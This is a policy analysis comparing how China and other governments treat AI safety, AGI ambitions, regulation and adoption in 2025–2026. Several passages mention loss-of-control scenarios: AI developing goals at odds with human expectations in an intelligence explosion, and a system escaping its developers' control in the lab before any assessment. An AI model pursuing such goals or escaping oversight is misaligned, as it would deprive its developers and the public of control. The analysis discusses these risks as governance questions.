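Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that AI should always be "under human control". Nobody in China has more authority, but his speech to an international audience did not give any ministry a task or a deadline. China's 2021 ethical norms had already required human control. Xi then opposed "overstretching the national security concept", which Mint interpreted as a criticism of American limits on chip exports.

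Xinhua's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026) leaves out the line about control, but this means little because the report is only four sentences long. It does include several questions Xi asked the audience, such as how people can get along with "thinking machines".

Two days before the speech, the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published a commentary under the pen name Wen Ping whose title translates roughly as "Let technology always be a tool of people". The timing suggests that Party editors and speechwriters had chosen the theme together.

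### The state security minister's article

On 13 September, the day before the new Framework appeared, Chen Yixin published a long article on AI *anquan* in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine run by the Cyberspace Administration. Chen heads the Ministry of State Security, which is responsible for intelligence and the secret police. Chen described six risks:

- Hostile forces use generative AI to spread political rumours cheaply and threaten "political security, institutional security, and ideological security".
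- AI speeds up hacking. Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, but did not allege that anyone had used them against China.
- Foreign agencies collect secrets with AI, and careless Chinese users type sensitive data into foreign products.
- Foreign governments restrict access to chips and other technology.
- Algorithms take part in governing society while laws and ethical standards lag behind.
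- Armies with better algorithms may win battles.

Most of these risks come from a human enemy or rival. The fifth is the main exception, and even it concerns how people govern with AI. Agence France-Presse noted that Chen did not discuss existential risk or the need to slow down. Yet the next day, the regulator whose magazine printed the article named loss of control as a core risk. The simplest explanation is that a spy chief looks for enemies while a standards committee looks for faults, though both call their work *anquan*.

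Chen asked for a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warnings, stronger security reviews, and faster legislation on AI research, development and use, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Chen also wanted more research on chips and software. In David Cowhig's English translation, innovation is the "primary driving force" and security is the "baseline requirement". The article is good evidence of what a powerful ministry wants, but it creates no duty for companies until another body turns its requests into rules.

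Dima (2026) reports in *Șeful serviciilor secrete din China se teme că AI poate amenința puterea* that Anthropic has accused Moonshot of passing its users' requests, including Chinese military surveillance images, on to Claude. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, so the accusation needs checking. If it is true, a Chinese company sent abroad the kind of data that Chen accuses foreign spies of seeking.

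The security establishment also wants more AI as a defence. Fu Xiaoqiang, president of a think tank linked to the intelligence services, proposed a national network that would use AI to detect threats in technology, finance and biology in real time. He made the proposal in November on the front page of the Central Party School's newspaper, according to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026), and also called for faster AI legislation and stronger central Party leadership over security.

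### The "intelligence explosion" in *Qiushi*

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi* published a warning about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better successors at an accelerating pace until they far exceed human ability. The article said that AI could then develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post on the article and the reactions to it (jacquesthibs, 2026).

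Some Chinese readers took the journal's term, 智能爆发, in the looser sense of an "intelligence burst". 爆发 is used for volcanic eruptions and outbreaks of war, and 爆炸 for bomb explosions. In October DeepTech's *AI一年进展或压缩到五周，辛顿、 Bengio等22位顶尖学者联名警告* (2026), a news report on a warning from 22 scholars, used 爆炸, so *Qiushi*'s editors could have used the more literal term. But the translation matters less here than it did for "general AI", because a burst of intelligence that threatens human survival is also alarming.

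The journal's authority is harder to judge. The Party's Central Committee publishes *Qiushi*, which prints Xi's speeches as well as articles by officials and scholars that may express only their authors' opinions. In May the journal ran an article by Yu Xiaohui, head of a state research academy, which repeated Xi's view that accelerating AI development is a strategic question for China. The November article does not call for a slowdown. It shows that editors who answer to the Party leadership now consider human extinction a suitable subject for Party readers, which is new, but officials have no instruction to act on it.

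### The talks with the United States

Washington and Beijing held one official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and the talks then lapsed. News outlets reported in July 2026 that the two governments would hold their first interagency consultations on AI safety under President Trump. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the aim was a common approach to the risks of the most advanced models.

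Xi and Trump were due to meet in Washington on 24 September. Two days later the governments agreed on a formal AI dialogue, with the next session due in November, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Trump had begun to call AI "super intelligence", and an order of 29 September gave American regulators 60 days to define the term. China's foreign ministry said it "respects" the change and "attaches importance" to the new term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

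Scholars have worked on the vocabulary for longer. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since October 2019 and produced three reports on AI terms. This work is useful preparation for officials, who might otherwise sign a statement about AI *anquan* that each side understands differently.

The presidents met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump said the next day that the two sides had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. The Chinese government's account is brief and adds little, as jacquesthibs points out, so the evidence for a substantive agreement comes from American statements. Xi and President Biden had agreed in November 2024 that humans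 should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent described the new understanding correctly, it extends that principle to other military decisions. It is unclear from Trump's remark what the guardrails would forbid, or how either country would check that the other was respecting them.

Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, told The New York Times in September that Beijing approaches the talks as an adversary and will never give up political security or control of its data for an international safety deal (the report is summarised in Digi24's *Șeful spionilor chinezi avertizează că IA poate fi o amenințare directă*). He may well be right, but an agreement is still possible, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed nuclear treaties while each regarded the other as its main enemy. Gao's view suggests that the likeliest agreements are those that give neither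 side access to the other's laboratories.

### Does the concern change the pace?

Beijing has publicly refused to slow AI development. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported slowing what he called the reckless pace of AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Two days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed American calls to slow down as "fearmongering". The suspicion is understandable, since Amodei had also argued for keeping chip export controls that are meant to keep China behind.

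Chinese scientists close to the government have expressed a similar view. Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory and advises the state on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development" comes first, the South China Morning Post reported. Gao would restrict only systems that can go beyond their design or change their own goals, but that might include many systems. In July Tang Jie told staff at Z.ai that the company would spend two years on AI that can improve itself and billions of dollars on understanding how AI makes decisions. Gao's restriction would probably apply to self-improving AI, but no rule yet requires anyone to check whether a system falls under it.

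The existing rules apply too late to limit the pace of AI development. The security assessment covers only services offered to the public in China, so a company can train a model and use it privately without an assessment. A system could therefore escape its developers' control in the laboratory before any assessment took place. Ethics reviews happen earlier, at the research stage, but do not single out very general models.

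Security fears can also speed up AI development, because a minister who thinks of AI *anquan* mainly as protection from enemies has a reason to want stronger models soon. When Anthropic released Mythos, which finds security flaws automatically, Beijing pushed domestic companies to match it, and Z.ai said in August that it had. Kyle Chan of Brookings reads Chen's warnings as an argument for China to move faster in using AI to find weaknesses and defend itself.

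### A real shift, or catching up first?

The case for a real shift rests on state media coverage of loss of control and on the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association. In February the scientist Zeng Yi told People's Daily (2026) that present training methods may not work on superintelligence, and that it would be better to slow down a little and lay solid foundations for safety. China Daily published the interview in English as *Superintelligence development* (2026), under the words "Better slow than sorry". Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, call the creation of the association, whose Chinese name puts "development" before "safety", a pivotal moment for the country's governance of the most advanced AI, though they expect it to face substantial domestic challenges.

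This evidence shows that concern about losing control has spread from a few scientists to the Party's newspaper, its regulators and its theory journal. Some Western commentators expect China to go further, and a New York Times opinion article in November predicted that it would become alarmed and clamp down on its AI companies. Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI* called that prediction fiction, but a state newspaper would deny it whether or not a clampdown was coming.

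On the other view, officials take the danger seriously but put catching up first. Zilan Qian told The Wall Street Journal that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things because their models are more advanced, and that Chinese researchers do not have the same culture of evaluating effects on society. Some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories think any existential threat is distant. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, which would explain why they worry less about AI that nobody could stop. A January report from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which Yu heads, offers the official compromise, describing AI development as a flywheel with safety built into its core so that it can keep turning.

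The second view fits the evidence on pace better. Since 2024, officials have written about loss of control more often and more bluntly, but they have also told companies to match American models and rejected calls to slow down. The first view could still prove right, because Chinese leaders often let a subject appear in journals and guidance before they make rules about it. A binding limit on training, or a compulsory test for self-improving systems before anyone runs them, would be strong evidence of a shift. Chen's proposed legislation would cover research and development as well as public use, so it could include such a limit, though Chen's list of dangers gives lawmakers little reason to write one.

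## How other governments frame the same goal

If Chinese lawmakers were to set a binding limit on training, they would go further than the United States or the European Union has. An American presidential order of June 2026 lets companies decide whether to show the government a new model before release. The European Union regulates the most powerful models but does not limit how powerful they can be. This section uses five questions to compare China's programme with those of the United States, the European Union and four other governments.

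| | China | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | Japan | South Korea | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an official text name AGI or superintelligence? | "General AI", to "explore" | AGI in a 2025 defence act; "Super Intelligence" now means all AI | AGI in a 2025 plan, not in the AI Act | AGI as a long-term risk (2021) | Not in the 2025 AI law | AGI research plan (2025) | Not in the AI Mission |
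| Who builds the models? | Companies, some with state shareholders | Companies | Companies, chiefly Mistral | Companies, chiefly American-owned Google DeepMind | Companies | Company teams using state-supplied chips | Start-ups and university groups |
| What does the state pay for? | Stakes in firms, compute vouchers, institutes | AI for science, defence contracts | Shared supercomputers | Public compute, safety testing | Chip industry, domestic models | Chips for model teams | Cheap compute |
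| Adoption target | 70% of smart devices and agents by 2027, 90% by 2030 | None | 75% of firms using AI, cloud or big data by 2030 | None for firms; AI training for 10 million workers by 2030 | 50% of people, later 80% | 70% of industry, 95% of public sector by 2030 | None |
| What binds developers? | Assessment and filing before a public launch | State laws; federal testing is voluntary | AI Act, with large fines | No general AI law | AI law without penalties | AI Basic Act, with small fines | Existing laws and labelling rules |

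The governments in the table differ least on who builds the models. All of them depend mainly on companies, whatever they promise in their plans, though Chinese companies are often closer to the state. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and that its valuation rests partly on expected state support. It also reports that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and regard it as one long-term goal among several.

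The Chinese state funds companies in ways that Washington mostly does not. According to American Affairs, a national AI investment fund started with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), and provinces must add their own money. The United States has no national compute vouchers and no national order to adopt AI across the economy.

### The call for an American AGI programme

The most explicit proposal for a state AGI programme came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory panel. The first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, a reference to the wartime effort that built the first atomic bomb. All 12 members of the commission approved the report.

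The commissioners wanted the government to have the power to sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies for the AGI project. They also wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement. Suppliers must fill DX orders before all others, so a company that makes electrical equipment might have to supply the AGI project before a hospital.

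The commission's definition of AGI combines two standards. AGI would match or exceed people across all cognitive domains, which is close to the usual meaning, but would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence. Planners of a crash programme would need to know which one they were aiming for, since they might meet the first standard years before the second, or never meet the second.

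Congress has not created the AGI crash programme that the US-China Commission proposed. A year later the commission gave priority to other ideas, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The first was a single agency for export controls and sanctions, and another was a "Quantum First" goal for 2030. The recommendation that covers AI is in a classified annex, so outsiders can't tell whether the commission repeated its call for the programme. Zhu Songchun made a public case for an AGI crash programme to China's political advisory body in March 2023, and China has not publicly adopted one either.

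Congress included a modest provision on AGI in the annual defence act, which became law in December 2025. The provision, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), orders the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officers and officials that meets at least once a quarter. The committee must write a policy for systems that "approach or achieve" AGI, forecast which technologies could lead to it, and assess whether American adversaries are pursuing it. A report is due by 31 January 2027, with a public version, and the committee's mandate ends that December.

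The section mentions AGI four times without defining it, although it defines "innovation ecosystem". Other clauses refer to "advanced or general purpose" AI, so a Chinese translator would face much the same problem that English translators have with 通用人工智能. The act requires the committee to analyse, plan and advise, but not to build anything.

### The Action Plan and the Genesis Mission

The main statement of American policy is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". In its preface, President Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". No Chinese plan discussed so far is as blunt about beating other countries, and *American Affairs* points out that the AI Plus Opinions never mention the United States.

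The measures under this title are more ordinary. The law firm Katten, in *White House Reveals AI Action Plan* (2025), counts more than 90 federal actions on innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy. They include faster permits for data centres, support for open-weight models, and places where companies can test AI products under relaxed rules. The plan appears not to mention AGI. Its drafters thought slow adoption in large, established organisations was holding the country back more than a shortage of models, which is close to the reasoning behind AI Plus. But the plan sets no percentage target for adoption, and McDermott Will & Emery, another law firm, describes its goals as nonbinding in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025). The plan directs agencies but provides no funding of its own.

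The Genesis Mission does have funding. Trump launched it in November 2025 with an order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), that describes the country as in "a race for global technology dominance". The Department of Energy must build a "closed-loop" platform that joins federal supercomputers and scientific data, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025). In a closed loop, an AI system proposes an experiment, automated equipment carries it out, and the system uses the result to choose the next one.

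The Genesis Mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). That means growth of about 7% a year. The target has the same weakness as the AI Plus percentages, because papers, patents and new medicines would each give a different measure of productivity.

Officials have compared the mission to the Manhattan Project, but the money is funding something quite different from what the commission proposed. MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* reports $293 million in research funding and a first list of projects in July 2026. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four. Projects receive about $1 million on average, although the largest, on nuclear energy, will receive $60 million over three years.

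A second round in October gave $159 million to 12 larger projects, or about $13 million each. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) describes one in which Commonwealth Fusion Systems will simulate how a fusion device operates. In another, Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory, hopes to cut the time it takes to design specialised chips from months to minutes. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the first year's total at 297 projects.

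These are applications of AI to science, much closer to the first field of AI Plus or the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Panshi platform than to an attempt to build AGI.

In July the White House also announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to the mission, from over 15 agencies. The announcement, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), lists childhood cancer, the electricity grid and the upkeep of bridges and buildings among its subjects. The agencies' contributions include datasets and research facilities as well as awards, so the total overstates the new cash. Some of the cash may not be new either, though Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has disputed reports that his office diverted existing research funds to it, according to Zhang.

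The US government also buys from companies that are trying to build AGI. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies still get most of the money for training their models from investors and other customers.

### The "Super Intelligence Force"

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, including software that recommends films. Under the October Genesis awards, a university will build an assistant to help tune a machine that separates rare isotopes, and the Department of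 Energy presents this work as "Super Intelligence" for science.

Mentions of superintelligence in American documents after September 2026 are therefore almost no evidence of American aims. Trump explained the new name by saying that the technology is "not artificial", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. Public opinion may also have influenced the change. Hindustan Times cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 71% of people preferred stricter guardrails on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. The president's science adviser had until 28 November to propose a legal definition that fits the name better, but Congress would still have to pass it.

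Five days after the order, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is to coordinate the government so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", as Trump put it in a statement quoted in Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. It is also to consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

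The Super Intelligence Force has so far required nothing of companies. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due within days of the Pentagon committee's. Under the reported charter described in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, laboratories might have to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round their safeguards. Democrats in Congress have questioned whether the task force will lead to enforceable protections. Clayton seems to give priority to being first, saying in an interview quoted in STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), "The risk of not being first is high."

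### What binds American developers

Federal rules on new models are mostly voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order of 2 June, sets up a procedure for models that are unusually good at hacking:

1. Security agencies design a classified test of a model's hacking ability and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models pass it and so count as "covered frontier models".
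3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can repair weaknesses before the general release.

Under the order, none of this authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The American procedure is optional and covers only hacking, unlike China's security assessment of public chatbots.

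States have filled some of the gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The Trump administration opposes such laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the removal of President Biden's AI policies among its achievements. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a December executive order, Trump told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An order can't repeal a state law, so the challenges depend on judges, and a single national rule would need Congress.

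### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 doesn't mention AGI. It regulates "general-purpose AI models", which can competently do a wide range of tasks, and adds further duties for those that pose "systemic risk". Chinese plans leave the distinction between such models and human-level AI unclear, whereas the Act regulates general models that already exist and takes no position on whether human-level AI will follow.

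Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document how they built them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers whose models pose systemic risk must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that threshold. This notice can come during training, earlier than China's assessment of services offered to the public. From August 2026 the Commission could fine a violator up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

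The compute threshold is already a poor guide to a model's ability. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 is well above it, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a stronger model, is below it. The Commission could still list Kimi K2.5 on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. But an automatic rule based on compute is poorly suited to Chinese developers, because a shortage of chips has pushed them towards methods that use less compute.

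The EU amended the Act in 2026 mainly to give companies more time. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in the National Law Review, reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July. The amendment postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. It also banned apps that make fake nude images of real people, from 2 December 2026. The duties on general-purpose models had started a year before the amendment.

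Europe's spending plans receive less attention than its rules. In the AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the Commission proposed up to five "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and a €20 billion fund to help build them. The plan describes the next generation of models as a leap towards AGI that matches human capabilities, and gives this as a reason to build the centres. It doesn't require anyone to build AGI, but it is as direct as anything in China's five-year plan.

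The EU wants 75% of firms to use AI, cloud computing or big data by 2030. A firm that only rents online storage could count toward this target, so the figure is as hard to interpret as China's 70%. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The Commission's Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 set aside about €1 billion to speed up adoption in fields including health care, manufacturing and farming.

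European officials often justify these plans as "AI sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, reviews 72 works on the subject and warns that a country can own a data centre and still depend on someone else's chips, software and updates. Tran also cites a 2024 study that found the EU's discussion of sovereignty gave more weight to competitiveness and independence than to citizens' control. Tran chose the works by hand, and most are in English, so the review is a better guide to what the arguments are than to how common they are.

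### The United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and India

The British government mentioned AGI earlier than most governments, and described it as a danger. Its 2021 National AI Strategy said the government took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AGI, meaning AGI whose goals conflict with people's. The government's current plans mostly concern growth. The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 made 50 recommendations, and the Compute Roadmap that July promised a twentyfold increase in public AI computing by 2030. The government also wants to train 10 million workers in AI skills by then. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models before release, but only by agreement with their developers. In 2024 the Labour government promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the start of 2026.

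In May 2025 Japan passed a law to promote AI. It lets the government investigate abuses and advise companies, and it requires companies to try to cooperate, but it contains no penalties. The AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopted in December 2025, aims to have half the population using AI at first and 80% later. About 27% had used generative AI in fiscal year 2024, according to a government survey. The state has also promised more than 10 trillion yen in support for AI and chips by 2030. Neither the law's title nor its definition of AI mentions AGI, but Japan's Moonshot research programme comes close to the idea. Since 2020 it has funded work towards robots that, by 2050, would learn by themselves, adapt and "evolve in intelligence" alongside people.

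South Korea wants to be one of the world's top three AI powers. In February 2025 its science ministry announced that it would seek about 1 trillion won for core AGI technology. In August it chose five company teams to build Korean models, lent them scarce chips, and planned to drop the weakest at regular reviews, a method Chinese officials call horse racing. The teams' target was 95% of the performance of leading foreign models. In January 2026 the ministry dropped two teams, one of them led by the internet company Naver, which had used part of Alibaba's Qwen in its model. South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026, with safety duties for models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Fines are capped at 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised at least a year's grace before imposing them.

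India concentrates on access to AI. In March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years. Some of the money subsidises chips that start-ups and researchers can rent for around 65 rupees, less than a dollar, an hour. The mission also supports models for Indian languages, and one recipient, the start-up Sarvam, presented a model with 105 billion parameters at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. AGI is not among the mission's seven areas of work. The government's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 rely on existing laws instead of a new AI statute, and separate rules on labelling AI-made images and video followed in February 2026. India resembles China in what it wants AI for, but it has no percentage target for AI use and far less money.

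### What governments offer abroad

The United States wants other countries to buy American AI as a complete set. In July 2025 Trump signed an order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), that told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to put such packages together. A package would contain chips, data centres, models, security and applications for places such as schools or hospitals. Federal lenders can help finance the sale. A buyer would get the strongest technology available but would depend on American suppliers and export rules for a long time.

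China's main offer is the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, the day before the World AI Conference opened, 29 countries signed an agreement to found it. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia among them. Graylin and colleagues add Brazil, Serbia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela from reports of the signing. No major Western democracy signed, though the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended.

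Xi told the conference that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation", not one country's solo. He promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, and cooperation centres with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Shared among the 28 founding members other than China, the training would come to about 36 places each per year, and developing countries outside the organisation may want places too. The training will help some ministries, but it won't give a country an AI industry. China's free open-weight models probably do more for foreign developers, who can use them without a treaty.

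The organisation overlaps with a UN effort. Ten days before the signing, the UN's first dialogue on AI governance for all member states opened in Geneva, where Guterres proposed a global fund for skills, data and affordable compute. Graylin reports two readings of the overlap. In the first, China is building a rival body to set standards before the UN agrees on anything binding. In the second, the organisation's training and compute programmes match the UN's so closely that the two could merge their work. Graylin thinks the first is right about China's intentions and the second about what the organisation will do, and advises Western governments to seek observer status.

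There is better evidence for the second half of that judgement. The organisation's published activities are training and development, which are useful whoever provides them. The list of signatories isn't evidence of intent, since Western governments may have been unwelcome or uninterested. The first work programme will be more informative, particularly if it includes technical standards that favour Chinese suppliers.

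A government could accept both offers by signing the Shanghai agreement, renting American chips and running a Chinese model on them. But either sponsor could restrict what it provides. Washington can withhold chips, as it does from China, and Graylin and colleagues note reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its best models.

### "America races, China applies, Europe regulates"

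Commentators often sum up the three largest programmes with this slogan. It describes the emphasis of each government's best-known document fairly well, but every part of it conflicts with the table.

The EU's AI Act has the largest fines and the clearest duties for general models, but China regulated public chatbots first and more strictly. Chinese companies need permission to release one, while European companies do not. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025), a dissertation that counts terms in policy texts from 2017 to 2024, describes China's model as the one characterised by binding law. Binding legislation made up 37.9% of the mentions of regulatory approaches in the Chinese texts. Counting mentions doesn't measure how strictly rules are enforced, so the chatbot comparison is better evidence. The EU, meanwhile, has postponed some of its rules and plans to spend billions on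 compute.

The phrase "China applies" fits the AI Plus targets and much of the state's attention, but other governments also promote AI adoption. South Korea set adoption targets of 70% for industry and 95% for the public sector in September 2024, almost a year before China published its own, and the EU and Japan have targets too. In September 2026 the White House opened America.gov, a website that uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to answer questions about public services and is due to handle passport renewals. China stands out for the number of officials who are accountable for adoption, from ministries down to city districts. Its planners also describe adoption in competitive terms. In American Affairs' translation, the five-year plan includes an instruction to "seize the commanding heights" of industrial applications.

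In the United States, companies such as OpenAI openly pursue AGI, while the federal government has mostly funded other things, so the phrase "America races" is misleading. American officials do talk about a race, far more than Chinese officials do in public. But the government's largest new programme applies AI to fusion, medicine and materials, and the one law that names AGI created a committee. Washington helps the companies by speeding up permits, buying their products, restricting China's access to chips and leaving most federal rules voluntary. Companies need little more than that to race, so the absence of a state programme doesn't mean the country is moving slowly.

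South Korea fits none of the three descriptions. It has a binding AI law, higher adoption targets than most, and a state contest to develop models that can catch up with the best foreign ones. Its science ministry has also explicitly requested funding for AGI. Judging by official texts alone, South Korea appears to be pursuing AGI more openly than China.

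## Is China racing to general intelligence?

South Korea's science ministry openly asks for money to develop AGI, yet hardly anyone describes South Korea as racing to it. Wanting AGI is only part of a race. A government is racing to AGI if it meets four conditions:

- It wants AGI.
- It expects AGI soon, within years rather than decades.
- It believes that the first country to build AGI will gain a lasting advantage, which others can't remove by catching up later.
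- It spends accordingly, putting money, chips and skilled people into AGI even when other projects suffer.

A government that fails one of these conditions will behave differently from one that meets all four. Many governments want fusion power, for example, but they fund it as long-term research because few expect it soon. A government that expected AGI within three years but thought it could copy the winner would let others make the mistakes.

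The claim that "China" is racing also treats the country as a single actor. ChinaTalk objected to this in a debate it staged in 2025 between an imaginary Believer and an imaginary Skeptic, because company founders, officials and investors want different things. The answers do differ from group to group:

| | Leadership | Research institutes | Leading companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants AGI? | Enough to "explore" it | Some say so openly | Yes, by their leaders' own account |
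| Expects it soon? | No public sign | Divided, with many doubts about today's methods | Few give dates |
| Thinks the first to build it keeps the lead? | Wants to lead in AI, but has not singled out AGI | Little evidence | Leading scientists expect to catch up |
| Spends accordingly? | No; it favours chips and wide use | Cannot afford to | Heavily for their size, but far less than American rivals |

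### Two pillars or one priority

The Jamestown Foundation makes the fullest case that China is racing to AGI. It argues that Beijing's strategy has two inseparable parts. Frontier breakthroughs would give the state a general intelligence under its own control, while diffusion brings growth and political support. In this view, each helps the other, so officials' attention to AI Plus doesn't show that they are indifferent to AGI. Hannas and Chang of CSET add evidence from the laboratories, including their team's count of hundreds of papers on abilities that current AI lacks.

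Kyle Chan's *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) and ChinaTalk both question whether China is racing to AGI. Chan finds it puzzling that Chinese executives talk about AGI constantly while their government hardly mentions it. Washington and Beijing see much the same stakes in quantum computing, fusion and space, but not in AGI. ChinaTalk judged that its Skeptic made the stronger argument, especially on government policy.

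Jamestown is right that a government can spread today's AI while working on tomorrow's, so AI Plus is not proof that Beijing is indifferent to AGI. But pursuing both doesn't amount to a race, since a government could do so and still expect AGI in 2050. The two efforts also compete for chips, because a chip running a factory's software can't train a new model at the same time.

### Who wants AGI?

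Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024, "Our destination is AGI." He used the English abbreviation, which avoids the ambiguity of the Chinese term. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, has said that the company's original goal was to explore what AGI ultimately is. Yang Zhilin named Moonshot after the mission of reaching AGI. Yan Junjie of MiniMax, another model company, has compared reaching AGI to the Long March, the Communists' retreat across China in the 1930s.

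Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has been the most explicit about AGI. In a presentation in autumn 2025, he defined it as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities and said the industry now regarded it as "a matter of certainty". He said AI would then move on to a superintelligence that can improve itself. Wu had explained the business reason earlier that year, saying that AGI would create the largest industry in the world because it would be able to do more than 80% of what people can do, and wages make up about half of the world's output.

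Some of this talk of AGI is advertising. Alibaba rents out computing power and gains when customers believe that AI will soon do most jobs. Other executives are more cautious, such as Baidu's head, Robin Li, who has said that today's most powerful AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there yet. Still, the heads of all four companies that make China's strongest models have named AGI as a goal, which suggests that these companies want it.

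The leadership's aims are harder to determine. Chan points out that Xi did not mention AGI at the Politburo's 2025 study session on AI. Jamestown nevertheless treats his call that year to "win the advantage" in AI as a tacit endorsement of AGI. It also says that his 2018 speech telling scientists to "bravely venture into the uncharted zones" of AI presupposed AGI ambitions, although he did not use the term. If a speech counts as a sign of AGI ambitions whether or not it mentions AGI, no speech by Xi could count against the theory that he is pursuing it.

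Chan's evidence also has a weak point. To show that the leadership had general-purpose AI in mind, Chan quotes a 2023 People's Daily article that contrasts specialised with general AI. But the quoted passage says that general AI is "also known as strong AI", a term that usually means human-level AI, and that it draws inferences as people do. The article's example is a more modest system that takes in text, images and speech and applies what it knows to a new task. According to ChinaTalk's Skeptic, the article also placed general AI in its early stages. Its author seems to have wanted something more capable than a 2023 chatbot, but not to have decided how much more capable.

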